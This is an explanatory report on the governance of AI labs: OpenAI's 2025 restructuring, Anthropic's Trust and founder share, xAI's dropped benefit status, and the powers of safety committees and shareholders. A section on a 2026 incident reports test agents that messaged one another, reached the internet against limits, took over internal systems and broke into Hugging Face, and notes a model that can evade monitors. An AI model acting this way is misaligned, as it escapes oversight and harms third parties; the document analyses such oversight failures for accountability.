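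OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but the nonprofit still ran the whole business. The nonprofit would also receive all profits above the caps on investors' returns, and OpenAI said the nonprofit alone would govern artificial general intelligence once it existed. Microsoft's license did not cover such technology, so OpenAI could choose not to sell it.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would have done separate charitable work, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had not committed to giving the public benefit corporation the nonprofit's mission.

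On May 5, 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that it would keep the nonprofit in control after all but would still remove the profit caps. It completed the restructuring that October. The table below draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the terms.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
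| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| Who governs artificial general intelligence? | The nonprofit | The plan did not mention it | The nonprofit has no special right to |
| What is the nonprofit's financial claim? | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion at the time, plus a warrant |
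| Must most directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |

### What the public lost

How much the profit caps were worth depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. To use invented numbers, suppose every investor would have reached their cap once OpenAI was worth $1 trillion. The nonprofit would then have owned all the value above $1 trillion, plus 2% of the first trillion.

- If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $220 billion under the old terms. A 26% stake would be worth $312 billion.
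- If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have had about $4 trillion under the old terms. A 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion.

In this example, the new terms are better for the charity until OpenAI is worth about $1.3 trillion, and worse above that. The public lost most in the case the caps were meant for, in which AI makes its owners extraordinarily rich. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real figures, because the company has not published the caps.

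The Foundation's warrant might make up some of the difference, but it requires a tenfold rise in the share price, which would value OpenAI at around $5 trillion or more. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would then get. The people who decide whether to halt a release belong to the Foundation, and Not For Private Gain also warns that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

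The mission also no longer comes first in decisions outside safety and security. Suppose OpenAI could spend $100 million lobbying against a law that would tax AI companies to support displaced workers. Under the old structure, the directors had to ask whether the campaign would help humanity. Now they can also consider how much money it would save shareholders. Critics particularly regret this change in lobbying, where profit and the public interest often conflict.

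The line between the two kinds of decision is not always clear. For example, a law requiring outside tests of AI models would affect both safety and profit. The directors would usually decide for themselves whether to treat their response as a safety matter, which would require them to ignore shareholders' financial interests, or as ordinary government relations, which would not.

OpenAI's nonprofit no longer has any special right to govern artificial general intelligence. The critics admit that this right would have been hard to reconcile with an IPO, since investors would not pay much for a company that might withhold its most valuable product. But they call the change "a poignant loss", because OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary to pay for this goal.

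### What the restructuring agreements protect

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is six pages long, and Delaware's attorney general set out similar terms in a separate statement. Most of the California agreement describes who must approve or hear about future changes. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

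- change its mission or anything else in the public benefit article of its charter;
- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its main assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

The rule that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions is in the public benefit article, so the PBC can't drop it alone, and investors can't drop it however many shares they buy.

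The approval comes from the Foundation's board, and most of its members also sit on the PBC's board, which weakens the safeguard. Those directors could propose a change in one role and approve it in the other. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N stock altogether, which would end the Foundation's control.

The attorney general's role is meant to make up for this. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a serious reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once the notice includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

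This right to notice does not include a veto, so an attorney general who disliked a change would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court. Three weeks' warning is still valuable, because stopping a sale is much easier than reversing one.

The protection for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is looser. Under the agreement, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, so abolishing that power would break the agreement. For other material changes to the committee's authority, the Foundation only has to give the attorney general advance notice, and the agreement sets no minimum notice period. The committee's full powers are set out in a board document of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it. Outsiders would find it hard to notice if powers they had never seen in full were gradually narrowed.

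A promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles, has even less protection. OpenAI promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An attorney in Delaware's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". California's agreement requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow. But the Charter is separate from the company's legal charter, and it is not listed among the documents that need the Foundation's approval to change. The critics say the promise would have to be in the legal charter to bind the company.

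The agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so it is harder to undo than a promise OpenAI made to itself. But a future attorney general who was less worried about AI, or more worried about losing jobs to another state, could agree to relax it.

### Whether OpenAI broke its promise

The case that OpenAI broke its promise is strongest on artificial general intelligence. In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, Sam Altman said such technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Less than three years later, they were no longer reserved for it. OpenAI also removed the profit caps, which it had presented as an important part of its charitable mission.

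Not For Private Gain, whose writers include a former OpenAI employee, called the restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the plan of December 2024. In its view, OpenAI had mostly kept the ability to build artificial general intelligence safely and for everyone's benefit, but had lost some of the guardrails that kept it from using that ability badly. But a company can make almost any compromise look generous by first proposing something worse. The promise dates from before 2024, so the fair comparison is with the structure that donors and employees joined.

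OpenAI's defenders can answer that the mission has not changed. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires the PBC to have the same mission as the nonprofit. The nonprofit also owns a much larger ordinary stake than before, and OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. In OpenAI's view, a nonprofit that ran out of money would have done less for humanity than one that owns a quarter of a valuable company.

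That is a reasonable argument for changing the terms, but it does not show that OpenAI kept them. OpenAI kept its promise that a charity would choose who runs the company, but broke its promises about extraordinary profits and who would govern artificial general intelligence, perhaps for understandable reasons.

### Anthropic's unpublished rules

Anthropic has said since it announced the Trust in 2023 that shareholders could change or end it. It also explained at the time that the majority required to do so would rise as the Trust gained power.

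Anthropic did not publish the agreement containing the terms of the failsafe, which lets investors remove the trustees. The argument over whether the Trust was powerless was therefore hard to settle, because outsiders were partly guessing at the voting threshold. A threshold of 60% might let a few large investors remove the trustees whenever they liked, whereas a threshold of 95% would make removal almost impossible.

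In October 2026 loops found nothing in the company's public charter that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the consent of the trustees and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way to end the Trust without the trustees' consent therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

Earlier versions of the charter had limited the Trust in another way. On certain matters, also listed in an unpublished agreement, the company needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by investors holding preferred shares. The Trust was originally due to elect three of five directors, which is 60%, while four of seven is 57%. In both cases the Trust's directors would have fallen just short and needed support from the investors' director or another colleague. The charter in force by October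 2026 no longer contained this rule, although loops thought an unpublished agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers. If the rule had really gone, its removal strengthened the Trust.

According to Bilanz, the Trust's terms were still undisclosed on October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus. The company's executives were already meeting investors to promote the offering. A private company has no general duty to publish such agreements, but Anthropic had spent three years citing the Trust as a reason to rely on the company. People who took jobs there in that time, or who supported lighter rules for AI because of the Trust, could not check how easily someone might abolish it.

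According to KSL, the prospectus also addresses what would happen if the Trust's special stock passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the company's charter, so they would still have a duty to consider the public. But the public would lose its best chance of having someone above the board enforce that duty.

### How the founders got their special vote

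Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to create them, partly to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

The charter then changed in stages. An amendment in September 2026 combined the Trust's 1,000 special shares into one without changing the Trust's power. The company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting rights and said in its filing that it would issue the founder share immediately before the offering closed. IPO investors therefore knew about the founder share but never voted on it.

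The Trust's directors could probably have stopped the charter amendment. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where an amendment normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. For most of that autumn the board had six members and one empty seat, and the Trust had chosen three of the six. Dario Amodei had a personal interest in the founder share, so he could not have used his tie-breaking vote. Unless the board voted when the empty seat was filled, at least one of the Trust's directors probably supported the change. Those who did may have thought that the founders would protect the mission better than outside investors would.

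The trustees may not have had a vote. Delaware law gives holders of a class of stock a separate vote on amendments that harm their rights, but the founder share did not take any directors away from the Trust.

The special condition on the Trust's fourth board seat may have been added in the same changes. When loops described the charter in October, the description mentioned no role for the nominating committee or employees in filling the Trust's seats, and Anthropic planned to create the employees' special stock only when the offering closed. If the condition was new, it reduced the Trust's rights, and the trustees would normally have had to agree to it. That would be a case of guardians giving up some of their own power while the company was eager to finish its IPO and one of their board seats was empty.

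### Who can end the Trust now

The failsafe reportedly requires 85% of the voting power. Its effect after the IPO depends on whether the founder share counts. According to Anthropic's summary, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", but it is unclear whether a vote to end the Trust would be one of those matters.

#### If the founder share counts

Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, far short of the 85% needed to end the Trust. Outside investors could not end it unless the founders joined them.

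The founders could not end the Trust alone either, but they would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points. That is about 70% of the Class A votes:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.70

The founders would need somewhat less help than this, because they own Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that they have about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into its charitable fund, which implies a total of around 17 billion before the offering. The offering and the private sale added about 1.3 billion, bringing the total to about 18 billion. Amazon, Google and the fund own roughly a third of these shares, all in Class N stock, which has no general votes.

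That leaves about 12 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 14% of them, which gives them about 7 percentage points of the total vote. In total they already hold about 57%, so they would need 28 of the remaining 43 points, or about 65% of everyone else's votes. This is a rough estimate, but a larger or smaller share count would not change it much.

The founders' planned donations might reduce these votes less than expected. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A founder who donates stock to a charity on such terms can still vote those shares.

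If the founders could not form a majority, the founder share would follow the Class A votes. Outside investors could then end the Trust, but only with the support of at least 85% of Class A shares, assuming everyone voted.

#### If the founder share does not count

If only Class A shares count instead, the founders' 14% is almost enough to block a vote by itself, which takes more than 15%. To win, outside investors would need nearly every other share, including those of employees.

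Shareholders would be very unlikely to reach the threshold. Many small shareholders never vote, and if the threshold applies to all existing votes rather than just those cast, every unused vote helps the Trust.

Anthropic's biggest corporate investors could not help much in either case. Zinner lists seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, that bought stock in the private sale. All of them received Class N shares, which generally gain a vote only when their owners sell them to an unaffiliated buyer.

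#### What this does to the Trust's independence

Outside investors cannot in practice dismiss Anthropic's Trust against the founders' wishes, whichever way the votes are counted. If the founder share counts, the founders can dismiss the Trust with the support of about two-thirds of the other votes. It is therefore misleading now to say that investors can dismiss the Trust if enough of them agree. That was a reasonable description before the IPO, and Fried and Reiter relied on it when they called the trustees only partly insulated.

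This protects the trustees well against investors who want faster profits, but less well in a dispute with the company's own leaders, whom the Trust's directors supervise. If those directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the share price fell by a third, the other founders might want him back, and many investors and employees might agree. Two-thirds support may be attainable in such a dispute, since more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023.

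Shareholders with about 30% of the Class A votes could still block the founders by keeping them just short of 85%, but the public would then depend on investors to preserve a body meant to resist investor pressure.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He may mean through the failsafe, or through the board seat that employees can help decide. Using the board seat would not require ending the Trust. If the Trust's directors fell out with management, the founders would control three seats, and employees could stop the trustees from replacing a friendly director in the fourth.

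#### Other changes to Anthropic's charter

Under Delaware's default rules, an ordinary charter amendment needs approval from both the board and a majority of the shareholder vote. The founder share can supply that majority alone, but the Trust can block a change, such as an attempt to give up PBC status, if its four directors vote together. Public shareholders have no comparable power as long as most of the founders agree. A charter can require more approvals than the default. The Trust's own stock would normally have a separate vote on any amendment that took away its right to elect directors.

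### xAI's change with no outside check

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. According to state records, the company had dropped this status by May 2024. It did not announce the change, which went unreported until CNBC wrote about the records in August 2025.

Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission when xAI removed its directors' duty to consider anyone but investors. The change was easy because no one at xAI had the job of objecting. xAI had no trustees. It also had no controlling charity, so attorneys general had no charitable assets to protect. Its investors could perhaps have refused, but if they cared only about money, they gained from the change.

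In Delaware, a public benefit corporation can generally become an ordinary corporation with the approval of its board and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. A promise that rests only on a company's legal form is therefore weak protection. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to convert because each has given another body some power to refuse.

### Who could have stopped each change

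| Change | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a capped-profit subsidiary (2019) | The nonprofit's board, or in principle an attorney general |
| xAI drops its benefit status (by May 2024) | Only its own board and shareholders |
| OpenAI plans to end nonprofit control (December 2024) | The nonprofit's board, which supported the plan, and the attorneys general, whose talks with OpenAI led it to retreat |
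| OpenAI removes the caps and becomes a PBC (October 2025) | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general, who set conditions instead |
| Anthropic creates the founder share (autumn 2026) | Its existing shareholders, and probably the Trust's directors |
| Someone tries to end Anthropic's Trust (after the IPO) | The founders if they agree, or holders of about 30% of the Class A votes if the founder share counts |

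The attorneys general are the only people on this list who work for the public, and they had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because it began as a charity. They had leverage because OpenAI badly wanted the restructuring, which some of its funding depended on. An attorney general who wanted new conditions today would have less to offer in return, unless the company needed permission for something else. That could happen with its planned IPO if investors object to the current rules.

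Nobody in a similar position has had to approve Anthropic's charter changes. Anthropic's founders, investors and trustees can change almost anything if they agree, so the public depends on at least one of those groups refusing a bad proposal. Going public has made such changes easier to see. A listed company must promptly disclose amendments to its charter, so the next change will not go unnoticed for a year, as xAI's did.

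## Whether the boards use their safety powers

There are few public examples of a mission board intervening over the safety of an AI model. Most of what is known comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Two formal delays at OpenAI

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models," according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial. According to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, on many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

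According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC became an independent board committee under Kolter in September 2024, so the testimony covered about 20 months. It is good evidence that the committee does something, but OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. Waiting three days for a test report would barely affect the company, while waiting two months as a rival launches a similar model could seriously hurt its business. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business.

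Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the committee also gets involved only after the Safety Advisory Group has recommended safeguards and Sam Altman, or someone he designates, has made a decision. To stop a release, the committee has to reverse that decision, but if it asks for another test, managers only have to wait. This may be why Kolter recalled many more informal delays than formal ones.

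Accounts of the committee's role differ. Сизов (2026) says in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the SSC has the final say on releases. The Preparedness Framework mentions only "oversight of these decisions." OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring agreements confirmed that the committee can halt a release. The company had promised to review it at least once a year.

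### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that got stuck on hard problems searched other companies' systems for the answers.

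The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet, both against the intended limits | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what the messages meant |
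| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal service | Received an alert, linked it to the tests, and advised that stopping them was not required |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed the tests |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| July 16 | Were targeting OpenAI's own networks | Had not yet connected their models to the break-in, which Hugging Face announced that day |
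| July 19–21 | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, began stopping the tests, made the connection to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

*Not For Private Gain* says that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

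OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it makes supervision more important. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

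OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The company says it left out the tests because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and has not said that cost was a reason. But how widely to run the monitors is the kind of safety decision in which the directors of OpenAI Group PBC must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

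The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the Foundation and the PBC, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI stresses that the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. The attack could have been foreseeable even though OpenAI could not have listed those weaknesses in advance. By July 7, its staff knew that agents in these tests had taken over an internal service, and they resumed the tests anyway.

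### What the committee knew and did

OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the SSC about the messages in May or the alert in June. The committee probably did not know what they meant, since the company's own incident leaders didn't. If so, it never had the chance to choose whether to challenge the decision to resume the tests.

The power to halt a release would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked months earlier whether the monitors covered internal tests. Thinking of that question takes time but not exceptional technical skill.

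After the break-in, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new security controls. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the committee was overseeing the company's review. This was an appropriate job for the committee, but if it had received earlier warnings, it was overseeing a review of its own conduct as well as management's.

Some members of Congress are dissatisfied with the review. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and said its report had "redacted many important details," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the logs the office had requested. OpenAI had reason to withhold some details because they could help other attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the date when the committee first heard about the problem.

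OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. When it announced the pause, it did not say who had made the decision or mention the SSC. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved it or only learned of it afterwards.

The later restrictions also slowed work on one class of models more than they slowed the company as a whole. In August OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. The computing it gave to models of that class fell by about 59% in a week, but other models got about 17% more, which made up for most of the drop, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A committee that wanted to slow the whole company would have to limit its total computing.

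### The releases that followed

On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence on that decision was mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that the absence of those monitors was one factor in the Hugging Face incident.

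The SSC, the safety committee with the final say, should have had a lot to discuss, but OpenAI did not mention it in either announcement. Sizov reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of the company's approach.

The committee also had little written guidance. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the framework did not specify safeguards for such models. Astra reached that level before OpenAI had made the update. OpenAI's managers were therefore devising the safeguards while judging whether they were sufficient, and the committee had no published standard to hold the managers to.

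Later that month OpenAI did delay a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission.

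These are the clearest cases of OpenAI giving up speed for safety, and as far as outsiders can tell, managers and researchers made the decisions. They had reasons for caution besides the committee. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due at the White House, and the Senate was already investigating the company.

### A part-time committee with an undefined remit

According to Fortune (2025), the SSC had four members in November 2025. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which makes five if nobody has left. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If each of the five members spent one day a week on the committee (an invented figure), their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee overseeing the work of 200.

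Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help the committee. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and had no chief executive as of September. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. The campaign rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point. That rating seems fair because the support agreement between the Foundation and the PBC is not public.

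Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not help the Foundation's case at the trial. When asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, he said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization." The Foundation could supervise the PBC without doing its own safety research, but it would need people who can check the PBC's.

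It is also unclear what the committee supervises, because its authority covers "safety and security" and OpenAI has not published a definition of that phrase. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with far more than "existential concerns," including chatbots that harm people's mental health. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A narrow definition would leave that contract to the PBC's directors, who could then consider how much money it would bring in.

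In November 2026, Christiano, a member of the SSC, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The SSC might be able to restrict this work if research that makes future models more dangerous counts as a safety matter, but not if its power begins only when there is a model to release.

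That statement shows that at least one member will disagree with the industry in public, but Christiano has only one vote on the committee. When he joined, he said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

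### Anthropic's limited release and changed promises

Anthropic has no committee with a published power to halt a release, so evidence about its board and the Trust is even more indirect. The best-known possible evidence is the limited release of Mythos in spring 2026. The Conway Daily Sun reports that during testing the model had found thousands of weaknesses in operating systems and web browsers that criminals or hostile governments could have used.

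The Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German credits the Trust with enormous influence over Anthropic. The trustees, or the directors they chose, may well have encouraged the company to limit access, but it is unclear whether they asked for the limit, agreed with it or only heard about it. The test results were alarming enough to explain the decision on their own.

The government also pushed to limit access. When Anthropic later wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed this on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

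Anthropic has also had incidents, disclosing in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers these incidents less serious than OpenAI's and attributes them to a vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests. The public does not know what the board or the Trust did about them.

#### The pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if its rivals carried on. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors approved the change and the trustees had a chance to object.

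The directors chosen by the Trust did not yet have a majority, so they could not have blocked the change without another director's vote. They may also have agreed with it. A pause by one lab achieves little if the others keep going, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue. But a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is useful because competition makes stopping unattractive, and a board set up to resist that pressure should have a good public explanation for giving up the promise.

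#### The training delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company's public offering had closed ten days earlier, so the delay is some evidence that its leaders are still willing to slow down after going public.

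The delay may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay also provides little evidence about the Trust's influence. Amodei might have acted because he expected the trustees to ask for a delay, or he might have done the same without a Trust.

### Telling deterrence from inaction

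Safety committees at two labs can look the same to outsiders even if one does much more to improve safety. Suppose each committee reviews 20 models and objects to two. At the first lab, managers expect hard questions, so they fix serious problems in ten of the other models before the committee sees them. At the second, managers fix nothing beforehand, and the committee's two objections concern missing paperwork.

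The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence about the SSC's influence within OpenAI. If staff had expected the committee to examine how they ran internal tests, they would have had more reason to turn on the monitors and to stop the tests in June. The committee's influence apparently did not extend to internal testing, but it may still be strong over releases, where managers know the committee will review the model.

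A few disclosures would make it much easier to tell the two kinds of committee apart:

| What the lab could disclose | What to expect if the committee has real influence | What to expect if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| How each release plan changed before and during the committee's review | Managers often made costly changes | Managers changed little except the documents |
| The length and cause of the SSC's two formal delays | At least one held back an important model over a serious danger | Both were short and procedural |
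| When the SSC learned of the warnings in May and June 2026 | Within days, followed by questions | After Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| The committee's staff, budget and access to models | It can run or commission its own tests | It relies on managers' summaries |
| What Anthropic's trustees advised on Mythos, the pause commitment and the training delay | They sometimes changed the outcome | They heard about decisions after managers had made them |

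The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, which is the natural place for this information. OpenAI had not published one when the campaign Not For Private Gain wrote in early September 2026, and the first was due about the end of October. The campaign asked OpenAI to include the SSC's interventions, its resources and what it had learned about the incidents. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the restructuring, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent."

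If the boards published everything, managers might tell a committee less, and directors might start arguing to impress the public. OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid most of that by waiting a year to publish and leaving out names and technical details. Dates, the length of delays and the number of times a committee overruled the chief executive would still be informative.

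## Who can hold directors to their public duties

A director's duty to the public has little force unless someone can sue when the director ignores it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, most of those who can sue are stockholders, who gain from profit. People whom a dangerous model would hurt cannot sue over how the board weighed their interests.

### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public's interests. If the company trades on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%.

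Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since its IPO closed in November 2026, so the lower threshold now applies and such a suit is far easier to start. At a hypothetical $100 a share, 2% of the company's roughly 18 billion shares would be worth $36 billion, but a plaintiff in a listed company needs only $2 million of stock, or 20,000 shares. A charity, a rich critic or a group of employees could hold that many. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it would be worth about $17 billion at its May 2026 valuation. The OpenAI Foundation owns much more than that, but most of its directors would be among those sued.

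Winning a suit is much harder, because directors of a public benefit corporation satisfy their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." If Anthropic's directors studied the test results for a risky model, discussed the danger and released the model anyway, a plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the release. That is nearly impossible when several competitors are selling similar models.

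Courts defer to directors partly because the duty to balance does not rank the interests. A judge has no formula for comparing a faster cure for a disease with a small chance of a terrorist attack, and would review the choice already knowing how it turned out. If judges often replaced directors' choices with their own, they would in effect be running the company.

A plaintiff would have a better chance challenging how the directors decided. For example, they might have released the model without reading the test results, or one of them might run a business that needed an early release. But owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, so a founder on the board with a fortune in shares can still count as disinterested.

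Even directors who lose in court may not have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. By default under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance competing interests is neither disloyal nor in bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest. A lab that wanted its directors to face damages for such a failure could say so in its charter.

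Shareholders can also sue because directors gave up too much profit, since shareholders' financial interests are among those directors must balance. Most shareholders have more reason to bring that suit than one demanding caution. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the challenged decision was made, so an investor who buys stock after an accident will usually be too late. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that there has been very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose, so nobody knows how a court would treat a case about AI safety.

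The public has no right to enforce directors' public duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Brian Israel, Anthropic's lawyer, told Time that as far as he knew there was "no way for the public interest to sue you to enforce that." Someone injured by a model could still sue the company under ordinary liability law, but usually only after the harm had happened.

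OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's in one respect, because they must leave profit out of safety decisions, while Anthropic's may consider revenue. Minutes showing that a board had approved a release to meet a revenue target would therefore be much stronger evidence against OpenAI's directors. But a shareholder who sued over such a decision would be asking a court to make the company earn less.

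### Who can sue Anthropic's trustees

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its creator must name someone to enforce it, or a court will.

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust write in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough.

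*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this arrangement "curious" for a body meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it make money from something unsafe. When one of the Trust's board seats stood empty for months in 2026, no large investor had a financial reason to complain. But if the trustees filled the board with directors who shelved Anthropic's best-selling model, investors could lose billions and could argue that the trustees had neglected stockholders' financial interests, which are part of the Trust's purpose.

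The company is not a much better enforcer. Its board would normally decide whether to sue, and the trustees choose most of the board. Managers might want to stop trustees who interfered too much, but they would have little reason to complain about trustees who left them alone.

Some shareholders might be willing to sue. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company could lose more from an AI disaster than it would gain from Anthropic's profits. Employees who worry about safety also own stock. But these shareholders would need to hold enough stock between them to sue, and they would have to pay lawyers to pursue a claim that might lower the value of their shares.

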